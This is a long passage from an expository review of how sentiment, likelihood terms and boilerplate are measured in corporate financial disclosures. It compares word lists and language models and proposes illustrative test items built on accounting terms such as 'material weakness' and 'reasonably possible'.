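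Zheng and colleagues suggest that managers changed how they write, partly because Loughran and McDonald published their word lists in 2011. Negative words were less intense after 2011 than before, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because a steady decline would produce a difference around any year. Negative words were also less intense after 2002, when new rules on internal controls were introduced.

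A word can lose intensity without changing its definition. "Impairment", for example, can become routine in annual reports and keep its accounting meaning. A reader of a 2018 report might reasonably find the word less alarming than a reader in 1997 would, but would still misunderstand what the company had done if they ignored the definition.

### Word lists learned from share prices

Researchers can also use share prices to identify which words are positive. Jegadeesh and Wu did this for 10-Ks in 2013, according to *Words Matter* (2025). García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, applied the idea to earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. They used data from 85,530 calls from 2006 to 2020.

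García and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate whether each word went with a rise or a fall in the share price over the four days around the call. To screen out coincidences, they repeated the estimate on 500 random samples of 5,000 calls. They kept a word as positive only if the share of samples in which it was positive exceeded the share in which it was negative by at least 80 percentage points, and they applied the reverse test to negative words. Only 75 positive and 94 negative words remained.

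To test the method, they built lists from calls up to 2015 and applied them to calls from 2016 to 2020. Company data such as the earnings surprise, the gap between actual and expected earnings, explained 1.7% of the variation in price reactions. The explained share depended on which words they added:

| Words added | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| Only on Loughran and McDonald's lists | 2.1% |
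| Only on the price-based lists | 4.6% |
| On both | 5.4% |

The advantage was much smaller on 10-Ks. A one standard deviation increase in words found only on the learned positive list was associated with a return 0.11 percentage points higher, while words found only on the learned negative list had no detectable effect.

García and colleagues' word lists classify some words oddly. "Think" is the most frequent positive word and "believe" is among the five most frequent negative ones, although "we think" and "we believe" are nearly interchangeable as hedges. "Confident" is also negative. García and colleagues argue that speakers use "think" and "believe" in different contexts. That may be true, but then the lists reflect those contexts rather than how strongly the speaker commits to a claim.

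The main objection to inferring a word's meaning from price reactions is that share prices respond to the difference between what investors hear and what they expected. If a company reports that sales "increased" by 2% when investors expected 10%, its shares may fall, even though the sentence still describes growth. Shares might also fall after managers call themselves "confident" if managers mostly use the word when they have poor results to explain.

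García and colleagues avoid relying on two researchers' opinions of each word, and their lists predict price reactions better. But they also say they aim to measure the positive or negative content of a text, and the objection is serious for that purpose because a model trained on price reactions could predict the market well and still misreport what a company wrote.

### Comparisons with language models

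Language models use word order and context, so they should avoid many of these errors. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (Bisharat and Hean, 2026) compared word lists, finance-trained classifiers and general language models on 2,264 sentences from financial news. Sixteen annotators with financial expertise had labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral, and the test used only sentences on which they all agreed. About 61% were neutral, which is the baseline in the first row below.

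| Method | Type | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | Baseline | about 61% | about 0.25 |
| Loughran and McDonald's lists | Word list | 64.3% | 0.51 |
| FinBERT-Tone | Finance-trained classifier | 91.7% | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3B) | Small general model | 92.1% | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Large general model | 93.6% | 0.93 |
| FinBERT | Finance-trained classifier | 97.2% | 0.96 |
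| RoBERTa-Large-Financial | Finance-trained classifier | 99.9% | 0.999 |

The word lists were barely more accurate than the baseline, while every model in the table exceeded 90%. Several finance-trained classifiers, including the top scorer, had trained on the test sentences, so their near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well they classify new sentences. FinBERT-Tone had not trained on the test sentences, and the small general model matched its score. Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed, did not score significantly higher than Qwen.

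These are news sentences with an obvious tone, so the results may not carry over to filings. Bisharat and Hean also ran the methods on 221 earnings press releases that 15 large companies had filed with the SEC. They had no human labels for these, so they compared the scores with financial results. Several methods gave higher scores to companies that had beaten earnings forecasts, but no method's scores were significantly related to the next day's share return. Neither result shows whether a model understood the text, because earnings and share returns don't measure what the text means.

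Siano (2025), in *The News in Earnings Announcement Disclosures*, also tested measures of news against share returns. A language model that represented words in context explained three times as much of the variation in returns as measures from dictionaries and older machine learning. Siano developed the approach in *Contextualized News in Corporate Disclosures* (2022) with a model based on BERT, an early language model, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

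Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, gave a more recent model, GPT-5.2, whole risk factor sections and asked it to rate the risk in each from 0 to 10. Its ratings averaged 10.0 for each of two reports: Silicon Valley Bank's for 2022, the last before the bank collapsed in March 2023, and Wells Fargo's for 2024. Wells Fargo may have deserved a high score, but because both banks received the maximum, the ratings cannot show which disclosed the greater risk.

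The model did distinguish between warnings within a filing. Chen and Guo estimated each heading's contribution to the Silicon Valley Bank score by removing headings in every combination and rescoring the rest. Credit risks contributed 4.04 points and general risk factors only 0.22. Chen and Guo had no expert ratings to compare with these figures, and GPT-5.2's training data may have included the bank's failure.

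Extra training on financial text does not reliably help with related tasks. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents and reports low F1 scores for both a small finance-trained model (15.8%) and the general model it was built on (9.9%). *Ebisu* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial language, found that leading models struggled to extract financial terms and recognise implicit commitments. Training on Japanese or financial text brought limited gains and sometimes made results worse.

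Language models are now clearly better than word lists at judging tone, but none of these comparisons tests whether a model picks the right sense of a technical term in a filing. A current model can almost certainly define "impairment" when asked, but it may not apply that definition when the word appears in the middle of a long risk section.

### A test item for technical terms

A tester can check whether a model interprets a term correctly by using minimal pairs, in which the term has its technical sense in one passage and its ordinary sense in the other. The set needs at least one term whose technical meaning is less serious than the word suggests and at least one whose technical meaning is more serious.

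The word "liability" can test whether a model distinguishes a financial meaning from an ordinary one. An invented company writes either "Our loyalty program is a liability on our balance sheet" or "Our loyalty program is a liability to our business." The first sentence means that the company owes rewards for points customers have collected, which is normal even for a successful program. The second means that the program is harming the business.

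In the 2004 auditing standard that Loughran and McDonald quote, "material weakness" means there is "more than a remote likelihood" that a company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement in its accounts. "Remote" is itself a defined accounting term. A reader who doesn't know the definition could take "material weakness" as a modest admission that something needs improvement. A 2007 revision replaced "more than a remote likelihood" with "reasonable possibility", so the reference reading should use the definition in force when the company filed.

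For each passage, the tester asks what it implies about the loyalty program or about the accounts:

| Passage | Right answer | Wrong answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our loyalty program is a liability on our balance sheet." | The company owes customers rewards | The program is harming the company | Overstatement |
| "Our loyalty program is a liability to our business." | The program is harming the company | The company only owes customers rewards | Understatement |
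| "We identified a material weakness in our financial reporting controls." | A material error in the accounts could go undetected | The company needs a minor improvement in procedure | Understatement |
| "We identified a material weakness in our regional marketing." | The marketing has an important flaw | A material error in the accounts could go undetected | Overstatement |

The third passage also allows an overstatement. A model that answers "the accounts contain a material error" has turned a possibility into a fact.

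A model that always applies the ordinary sense of a word will overstate the risk in the first passage and understate it in the third. A model that always applies the technical sense will fail on the second and fourth. If a test contained only words like "liability", always applying the ordinary sense would look like a general tendency to exaggerate risk.

The tester should count a pair as correct only if the model gets both passages right. A method that uses only the term gives the same answer for both passages, so it never gets a pair right.

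Two follow-up tests help explain why a model misread a passage. The tester can ask the model to define the financial term on its own, and can rerun the passage with the definition in place of the term. If the model defines "material weakness" correctly but misreads the original passage, it has failed to apply the definition. If it still gives the wrong answer when the passage spells out the definition, something other than the term is causing the error, perhaps how the model judges severity.

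The meaning of "restated" also depends on its object. "We restated our 2024 earnings" normally means that the published accounts contained an error, whereas "We restated our 2024 credit agreement" means only that the company and its lender rewrote a contract. Loughran and McDonald's list classifies the word as negative in both sentences, and it was the seventh most frequent negative word in their sample.

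## Words of probability in accounts and in language models

The 2004 definition of a material weakness relied on "remote", one of three terms that US accounting rules use to sort uncertain losses. The others are "probable" and "reasonably possible". The term that fits a lawsuit determines whether the company takes a charge against profit, describes the case in a note to the accounts, or can leave it out. All three are verbal probabilities, words or phrases that state a likelihood without a number. They also have looser everyday meanings, and a model that applies those meanings to a note can misjudge how likely the company thinks a loss is.

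### The US rule on uncertain losses

The rule is Topic 450 of the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC 450), the official collection of US accounting rules. It replaced a 1975 standard called SFAS 5, a name older papers use. ASC 450 covers loss contingencies, which are existing situations, such as a pending lawsuit, that may end in a loss depending on future events.

| Term | Definition | What the company must do |
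|---|---|---|
| Probable | The event is "likely to occur" | Record a charge if it can reasonably estimate the amount; if it can't, describe the matter in a note |
| Reasonably possible | The chance is "more than remote but less than likely" | Describe the matter in a note, with an estimate of the possible loss or a statement that it cannot make one |
| Remote | The chance is "slight" | Usually nothing, though guarantees of another party's debt are an exception |

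The definitions contain no percentages, but accountants commonly take "probable" to mean at least 75 or 80% and "remote" to mean about 10% or less. "Reasonably possible" covers everything in between, so it can describe a 15% or a 70% chance of loss.

A charge also conveys a likelihood, even if the note never uses the word "probable". A company may record a loss only if it considers the loss probable, so "we have accrued $12 million for this claim" places the claim in the top category. The absence of a charge is harder to interpret. The company may think a loss is unlikely, or it may expect to lose but be unable to estimate the amount.

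The recorded amount can be lower than the loss the company expects. If the company can estimate only a range, and no figure in it is a better estimate than any other, it records the lowest. A company that expects to pay between $10 million and $30 million would then record $10 million and disclose that it could lose up to $20 million more. A model that reports $10 million as the expected cost gets the likelihood right but understates the severity.

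Accounting rules are stricter about recording gains than losses. A company that is likely to win a lawsuit generally records nothing until it has realised the gain. A model that treats the missing asset as a sign of doubt would overstate the company's risk.

### "Probable" under international standards

Companies in more than 100 jurisdictions, including Australia, South Korea and the European Union, use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The IFRS standard for uncertain losses, IAS 37, defines "probable" as more likely than not, meaning a chance above 50%. A company must record a loss if it has a present obligation, will probably have to pay, and can estimate the amount reliably. If payment is possible but not probable, the company describes the matter in a note unless the chance is remote.

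Suppose two companies face identical lawsuits, and each puts its chance of losing at 60%. The company that uses IAS 37 records a charge, while the one that uses US rules, with the conventional threshold of 75%, only discloses the lawsuit in a note. If both later raise their estimates to 80% and expect to pay between $10 million and $30 million, with every amount in the range equally likely, the US company records $10 million and the other records the midpoint, $20 million.

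The two boards that set these standards recognised the difference in their joint standard on revenue, where the international version uses "highly probable" and the US version uses "probable". Foreign companies can file IFRS accounts with the SEC, so both meanings of "probable" appear in EDGAR. A tester who collects notes from there has to record which standards each company used.

### The percentages accountants give

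In 2015 the Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB) and the Korea Accounting Standards Board (KASB) asked auditors and preparers of accounts what these words mean in numbers. The boards' *Accounting Judgments on Terms of Likelihood in IFRS* (2015) gives preliminary results from 661 people, 464 of them in Korea. One passage gives the Australian total as 179, but the breakdown by profession adds up to 197, the figure in AASB's *Summary of Preliminary Analyses*.

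The boards' staff found about 32 terms of likelihood in international standards and tested 14 of them. Respondents gave the lowest and highest probability that each term could represent, once with the term on its own and once with it in a passage from a standard. The table shows auditors' average midpoints, in per cent.

| Term | Australia, alone | Australia, in a passage | Korea, alone | Korea, in a passage |
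|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 94.0 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 89.8 |
| Probable | 73.3 | 62.9 | 78.0 | 75.3 |
| Likely | 70.8 | 64.1 | 78.0 | 57.9 |
| Reasonably possible | 59.3 | 54.6 | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| Possible | 48.6 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| Unlikely | 21.6 | 28.6 | 22.5 | 11.7 |
| Remote | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 9.6 |

The groups agreed closely on the terms at the extremes and much less on those in the middle. For "probable" on its own, the average range was 60 to 87% among Australian auditors and 68 to 88% among Korean auditors. Both ranges start well above the 50% threshold in IAS 37, so even accountants who use the standard may require a higher probability than its definition does.

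Context strongly affected how people read these words. Korean uses the same expression for "probable" and "likely", and auditors interpreted it as a 78% probability when they saw it alone. Korean respondents as a whole read it as 74.7% in a passage on intangible assets and 57.7% in one on impaired assets. Assigning each word a single number would miss this 17-point difference, which came entirely from the surrounding text.

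Respondents also set a slightly lower bar for "probable" when recording a liability than when recording an asset, at 62.0% versus 63.6% in Australia and 70.9% versus 74.7% in Korea. AASB and KASB call this conservative, because it means companies record losses sooner than gains. The Korean readings of "remote" were less conservative, at 9.9% in a passage on assets but 26.8% in one on disclosing liabilities. A company that considers a 25% chance remote would leave out lawsuits that others disclose. However, the Korean standards translate "remote" differently in the two passages, which may account for much of the gap.

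Respondents disagreed most when a term was negated. Australian respondents read "no longer probable" as 43.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, compared with 11.6 for "probable". The phrase means only that the chance has fallen below a threshold, so respondents had to guess how far.

These figures are preliminary, but the final report's findings were consistent with them, according to IAS Plus' *KASB and AASB publish final study on the influence of cultural background* (2016). Korean accountants set a significantly higher bar for "probable" than Australians did, and Australians use "likely" and "probable" in almost the same way, according to a news release quoted in Disclosure Hub's *Eye of the beholder* (2016).

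But the survey is a poor reference for US filings. Its respondents put "reasonably possible" above 50%, which would count as "probable" under IAS 37. Under ASC 450, "reasonably possible" is a separate category below "probable" and can describe a chance as low as 15%. A survey of people who use US rules would give more suitable percentages for US notes.

### How models read everyday probability words

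The broadest recent test of models is from August 2026. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used three kinds of prompt:

1. The model gives a number from 0 to 100 for the word and nothing else.
2. The model gives a number and a short explanation.
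3. The model names a word for a given number and then, in a separate query, gives a number for that word.

The models put the words in the same order as people did, based on averages from 20 earlier studies, and almost always placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" correctly. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

That 14-point gap depends on the choice of reference. In the human studies, some people treat "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%, so 37% is an average of two meanings. It is also well below the Australian accountants' estimates, which were 49 to 51% for the word on its own, matching the models, and 42 to 45% in a passage.

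Other words also shifted upward, but by less. Petridis and colleagues report the sum of the numbers for each pair of opposites. Half the difference between the models' sum and the human sum is the average shift per word.

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average shift per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely and likely | 85 | 95.7 | +5.4 |
| Improbable and probable | 84 | 91.3 | +3.6 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93 | 95.7 | +1.4 |

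A 5-point shift gives a signed risk error of +0.05 for "we are likely to lose the case" and −0.05 for "we are likely to win". Petridis and colleagues also tested whether the shift was larger for negative words such as "unlikely". It was about 2 points larger with the number-only prompt, but there was no significant difference when models explained their answers. They call the evidence suggestive.

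Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more stable but did not remove the upward shift. It also caused some errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes reversed the scale and in one trial gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. Another small model, asked about "almost certain", estimated how likely the prompt's text was to appear in ordinary writing. A tester can catch such errors by including a few words with obvious answers.

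The third prompt tests a round trip from number to word and back. If a model describes 70% as "likely" and later reads "likely" as 75%, its error is 5 points. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points on numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 100, so a useful model has to do better. Some error is unavoidable because a model uses only a limited number of words.

| Model | Average round-trip error (points) |
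|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Always answering 50 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 27.7 |

Large models did much better than small ones. Stronger models have since replaced the best of them and probably do at least as well. But a small error shows only that a model is consistent with itself, because a model that described 70% as "unlikely" and read "unlikely" as 70% would have a perfect score.

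*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), a preprint of a study later published in *npj Complexity*, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 people on 17 expressions of probability. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median answer differed from people's by 15 points on "likely" and by 10 points on "probable" and "unlikely", but was the same on "highly likely" and "almost certain". Most of these gaps are absolute, so they don't show whether the model read the word as stronger or weaker than people did. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), an article on the published study, gives the example of a model using "likely" for 80% when a human reader assumes about 65%.

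Belem and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4 interpreted expressions of uncertainty much as people did. They asked 94 people and ten models how confident a named speaker was about statements that nobody could check, such as that the speaker's boss has two pets. Across 14 expressions, GPT-4's average answers differed from the human averages by 4.6 points, while a typical participant's answers differed from them by 8.9 points.

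The two results are compatible, because a model can be close to the human average over many words and still be 10 or 15 points off on a few of them. Errors on individual words matter more for filings, because a company may use the same term in every litigation note. Belem and colleagues also found that models' answers varied much less than people's. If a model always answers 70% for "likely", its answers don't show that competent readers range from perhaps 60 to 85%.

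### When the model has its own view of the claim

The agreement was weaker when models had prior knowledge of whether a statement was true. Besides the trivia statements, Belem and colleagues tested 400 statements based on school science questions. Nine of the ten models again showed a significant gap, of 6 to 17 points, between true and false statements.

They also give an example from June 2024, when they asked ChatGPT for headlines for two passages with the same structure, in which scientists believed that something was "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". There are good reasons to trust the first claim more than the second, but the scientists in both passages had expressed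 the same confidence.

Knowledge of the outcome can distort a model's interpretation of litigation notes, because many of the cases have since ended. If a company wrote in 2019 that a loss was "remote" and then lost in 2021, the model's training data may include the verdict, which could lead the model to assign "remote" a higher probability. This would look like a misreading of the word, although the model might interpret it correctly in a case absent from its training data.

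A tester can measure the effect by giving the model each note twice, once as filed and once with an invented company name and altered case details. The accounting term and the rest of the wording stay the same, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from information or associations the model has about the company and the case.

### Reading a word and choosing one

A model interprets probability words when it reads a filing and chooses them when it writes a summary. The same bias has opposite effects in the two tasks. Suppose a model takes "unlikely" to mean 25%, while investors take it to mean 20%. When the model reads "a loss is unlikely", it overstates the risk by 5 points. When it writes "unlikely" to convey a 25% risk, investors understand 20%, so the summary understates the risk by 5 points. Petridis and colleagues expect this understatement to give users false reassurance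 about bad outcomes.

Direct evidence on how models choose words points the other way. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of simulated probabilities and asked them to pick one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The settings included floods, cancer and gambling, but not finance. All nine models tended to choose terms that were too strong, judged against published ranges. GPT-5.4, which both studies tested, had an average bias of only 0.01, but its typical error in either direction was 0.08. On the evidence so far, a tester can't infer how a model chooses probability terms from how it interprets them.

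The study's main score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether a model uses stronger words for higher numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and chose the same word every time it saw the same input. Most of the other models, which were much smaller, scored below 0.8. All the models did badly at describing how uncertain the estimate itself was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 on this task, mostly because it kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". Its score rose to 0.57 with another measure of uncertainty, so the choice of measure explains part of the low result. Filings also contain this kind of uncertainty. For example, "We cannot estimate the range of loss" is about what the company knows, but a model could easily turn it into a statement about how likely the loss is.

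In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also mainly study how models use these words. They had models answer mathematics, science and medical questions with expressions such as "probably", then used how often the answers were right to work out what number each expression should stand for. If a model's "very likely" answers are right only half the time, the phrase should stand for 50%. Those numbers reflect the model's own confidence rather than how it reads a company's "very likely". Their table of human values for 115 expressions, averaging 336 ratings each, could serve as a reference for everyday wording outside the notes.

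None of these five studies required models to apply the definitions in ASC 450 or IAS 37. Several include "probable", but as an ordinary word. Their results can therefore be used to estimate how models read "likely" in a risk factor, but give little indication of whether a model recognises "reasonably possible" as an accounting category.

### One litigation note with everyday and accounting values

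Consider an invented note from a company that uses US rules:

"A former distributor has sued us for $40 million. We do not consider a loss probable and have recorded no liability. A loss is reasonably possible, but we cannot estimate the amount."

In everyday English, "not probable" suggests "improbable", so a reader might put the chance of a loss at 15%. Another reader might focus on "reasonably possible" and say 59%, as the Australian auditors did when they saw the phrase alone. Under ASC 450, "not probable" means only that the chance is below the threshold for a charge, and "reasonably possible" means it is more than slight. With the conventional boundaries, the note is consistent with any chance between 10% and 75%.

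A tester may want a narrower reference range. Suppose a panel of accountants reads the whole note, including the size of the claim and the history of the case, and settles on 30 to 50%. Each error in the table is the distance from the nearest edge of the range.

| Reading of the note | Probability | Error against the definition (10–75%) | Error against the panel (30–50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not probable" as "improbable" | 15% | 0 | −0.15 |
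| "Reasonably possible" at its everyday value | 59% | 0 | +0.09 |
| A loss is probable | 80% | +0.05 | +0.30 |

If the company would have to pay the full $40 million, the expected loss is $6 million on the 15% reading and $23.6 million on the 59% reading. The definition is so broad that both readings have zero error against it. The panel does distinguish them, but it uses evidence beyond the accounting term, so a model could give a probability outside the panel's range and still have understood the term perfectly.

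The number can also hide a mistake about the category. A model that answers 59% might add that the company expects to lose, because a loss is then more likely than not. That inference would be sensible under IAS 37, but the US company has said that a loss is not probable.

### A test item for likelihood terms

The test should therefore ask for the accounting category as well as a number. For each note, the tester states which standards the company uses and asks three questions:

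1. Does the company treat the loss as probable, reasonably possible or remote, or does the note not say?
2. Do the rules call for a charge, a note or neither?
3. What range of probabilities does the wording support, if any?

The passages below are invented and assume US rules.

| Passage | Category | Treatment | Likely mistake | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We have accrued $12 million for this claim." | Probable | Charge | A loss is only possible | Understatement |
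| "A loss is probable, but we cannot reasonably estimate it." | Probable | Note | No charge, so a loss is not probable | Understatement |
| "A loss is reasonably possible." | Reasonably possible | Note | The company expects to lose | Overstatement |
| "We consider the chance of a loss remote." | Remote | Usually neither | A loss is reasonably possible | Overstatement |
| "We may incur a loss." | Not stated | Cannot tell | Any of the three categories | Either |

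The accrued claim tests whether the model can infer the category from the accounting treatment when the word is missing. The claim with a loss the company cannot estimate tests whether the model makes the opposite inference, which is invalid. The last passage is included because a model may supply a category for the fifth note after processing four that have one.

Comparing a model's category with its probability range helps to locate the fault. A model that gives the right category but a range of 50 to 60% for "reasonably possible" has learned the rule but still uses an everyday value for the phrase. A model that gives the wrong category but a range inside the correct one has probably interpreted the note as ordinary English, an error that a test of numbers alone would miss.

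The tester can then change only the accounting standard. For "a loss is probable, and we have recorded a liability", the supported range should start at about 75% under US rules and just above 50% under IAS 37. A model that gives the same range both times does not take the standard into account. Answering "above 50%" for both understates the risk in the US filing, while answering "above 75%" for both overstates it in the IFRS filing.

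## Generic risk warnings and what they tell a reader

Risk factor sections contain many boilerplate warnings, which are general enough to appear unchanged in many companies' filings. Two examples are "Our results could suffer if economic conditions worsen" and "We may incur a loss," which fits no accounting category. A reader learns little about a company from these warnings because they apply equally to its competitors. But the same section can also contain warnings that matter, and a model has to tell the two kinds apart.

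People often use "boilerplate" for text that is merely standard, repeated or long, but such text can be informative:

- Standard wording is the usual way to express something. Many filings contain "We identified a material weakness" in nearly the same form, yet most companies could not truthfully write it.
- Repeated wording is the same as last year's. "One customer accounts for 40% of our sales" is still specific to the company in its fifth annual report.
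- A long section may be long because the company has many unusual risks to explain.

Whether a warning is boilerplate also depends on which companies' filings it is compared with. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (2026) used a language model to sort 10,688 risk factors from the 2024 10-Ks of large US companies. Interest rate risk appeared in the filings of 83% of banks but only 22% of all companies. "Rising interest rates could reduce our lending margins" is therefore unremarkable in a bank's filing but would be informative in a software company's.

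### How researchers measure boilerplate

Researchers can't check by hand whether each of a million sentences would fit another company, so they count features that tend to go with generic text. *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality* (Aikawa and Yoshida, 2026) does this for the risk sections of 1,977 Japanese companies over ten years.

They first looked for eight-word sequences that appeared in at least 30% of all companies' disclosures in the same year. They classed any sentence with such a sequence as formulaic:

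boilerplate = words in formulaic sentences / all words

The model for this work was a 2017 study of US 10-Ks by Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, which identified boilerplate using four-word sequences found in at least 75% of filings. Aikawa and Yoshida think the thresholds differ because software splits Japanese text into smaller units. Researchers choose the cut-off by judgement, so boilerplate percentages from different studies are not comparable.

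One measure of specificity divides the number of words in names, places, amounts, dates and similar items by the number of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It can be misleading, because a sentence that names the EU's AI Act counts as specific even if thousands of companies could use it.

To measure repetition, which they call stickiness, they matched each sentence with its closest counterpart in last year's text and counted the characters that had changed:

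stickiness = 1 − (characters edited, added or deleted) / (characters in both years' texts)

A score of 1 means nothing changed. Suppose a company with a 60,000-character risk section changes "three suppliers" to "one supplier". That takes five single-character edits, so stickiness is 1 − 5/120,000, or 0.99996, even though the company's supply has become much more fragile. The measure shows how much text changed but not whether the change matters.

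In 2019 Japan's financial regulator told companies to make their risk descriptions more specific. Aikawa and Yoshida compared the years before and after:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length (characters) | about 2,100 | about 3,400 |
| Boilerplate | 32.9% | 32.8% |
| Specificity | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Stickiness | 0.957 | 0.922 |

Companies wrote much more text and revised more of it, but it was no less generic. Changes in a company's boilerplate were almost unrelated to changes in the text's length, specificity or stickiness, with correlations between -0.03 and 0.03. Testers therefore can't find generic passages by picking long or unchanged ones.

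### Whether risk factors inform investors

A warning is evidence of danger only if companies in danger are more likely to give it than safe ones. Suppose 5% of companies will have a serious data breach next year. If 60% of those companies and 30% of the others warn of a breach, a company that gives the warning has a 9.5% chance of having one. If 95% of the first group and 90% of the second give the warning, the chance is only 5.3%, barely above the 5% average for all companies.

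*Essays on Risk Factor Disclosures* (Marwaha, 2023) reviews research linking differences in companies' risk disclosures to their share prices and earnings. Campbell and colleagues reported in 2014 that the risks a company disclosed were associated with the volatility of its shares and with how strongly they moved with the market. Filzen found in 2015 that updates to risk factors were associated with unusual share returns and later falls in earnings. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured the specificity of disclosures by the proportion of names and similar items in the text. Aikawa and Yoshida cite that study's finding that more specific disclosures were associated with lower market uncertainty.

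Changes in wording can be informative too. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, in *Lazy Prices* (2020), found that US companies that made the largest year-to-year changes to their reports went on to have lower share returns than those that made the smallest. They concluded that investors had been slow to notice the changes.

Other studies are less favourable about how much risk disclosures tell readers. Dyer and colleagues found that 10-Ks became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, and contained more boilerplate. Bao and Datta (2014) sorted risk factors into 30 topics and found that 22 had no clear effect on how risky investors thought the company was, three raised perceived risk and five lowered it, so a warning can reassure investors. Marwaha reports that Beatty and colleagues (2019) found that the link between risk factors and market reactions weakened significantly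 after 2008. Most of the favourable studies used few or no filings from after the financial crisis.

Marwaha's work supports the common complaint that fear of lawsuits makes risk factors harder to read. Marwaha measured a company's legal risk by the chance that its regional federal appeals court would assign a panel dominated by Democratic appointees, whom earlier research treats as less friendly to business. Marwaha used this measure because companies can't choose which judges sit on that court. Where the chance was higher, companies' risk factors were more complex, measured by sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Complex risk factors were associated with larger differences in what investors knew about the company.

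Marwaha also found that risk factors change and become more negative and uncertain in tone when a new chief executive arrives, but that these changes do not inform the market. This seems to conflict with *Lazy Prices*, but both results are plausible if some edits report new facts and others only reflect a new manager's caution.

The favourable and unfavourable studies are also compatible. Most of them measured risk disclosure by counting keywords across whole sections, and a few specific passages can make a section track a company's risk on average, even if the rest are generic. None of this research shows that any particular warning is informative, but a model has to judge whether each one is.

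### Warnings about AI

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. Some of these companies may have copied a fashionable warning, but others may have had good reason to include one, since a company that uses no AI can still lose customers to a rival that does.

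Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also hand-labelled 444 sentences from 50 companies by type of risk. They found broad boilerplate in the filings of both large technology companies and randomly chosen ones, but did not measure how common it was. Meta, for example, wrote that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products or services". In one of their more concrete examples, the asset manager Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies acknowledged that it could not fully check how AI systems turn inputs into outputs, though many other users of AI could write the same.

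Jaworski and Sutton (2026) measured it in *The AI Risk Observatory*, using 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate each passage at one of three levels, and assigned each report the level that most of its passages received. The shares below are based on the 643 reports from 2025 that mentioned AI as a risk.

| Level | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
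| Boilerplate | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | about 11% |
| Moderate | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | 78.5% |
| Substantive | The company has set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with EU law by a stated date | 10.4% |

Boilerplate looks rare here mainly because the middle category is so broad. Thousands of companies could also publish the "moderate" example unchanged. If naming a topic such as regulation isn't enough to make a warning specific, the share of boilerplate could be several times 11%. Jaworski and Sutton compared some of the model's other labels with one person's labels, but they report no such check for this rating.

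Generic AI warnings may be informative in aggregate, even if each one tells a reader nothing. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024) found that companies disclosing more AI risks had more volatile share prices, and that option prices implied more future volatility. The number of warnings may indicate how exposed a company is to AI, or only that it belongs to a volatile industry.

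### Risk sections written with AI

Companies now also use language models to draft these texts. Slack-Jorgensen (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise use AI for first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings. Irons, in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, ran two commercial AI detectors on corporate disclosures and found significantly more AI-like text around the release of GPT-4 in early 2023.

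Giulia Redigolo of the Spanish business school Esade and Niccolò Marcarini studied the effect of AI-generated text on risk factors, using more than five million sentences that US companies published between 2019 and 2024. According to Redigolo's summary, Esade's *When AI writes risk*, AI-generated sentences became 38% more common after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Sections with more of them were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. After companies released these sections, trading volumes were lower, price reactions weaker, and prices took longer to reflect the information.

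Redigolo suggests that the response may be weaker because standardised language makes new information harder to spot, or because investors expect to find little and stop reading closely. Filings with more AI text also attracted a larger share of trading by individual investors, which is a concern because these investors have fewer other sources to consult. However, the study found no clear decline in how accurately prices reflected information overall.

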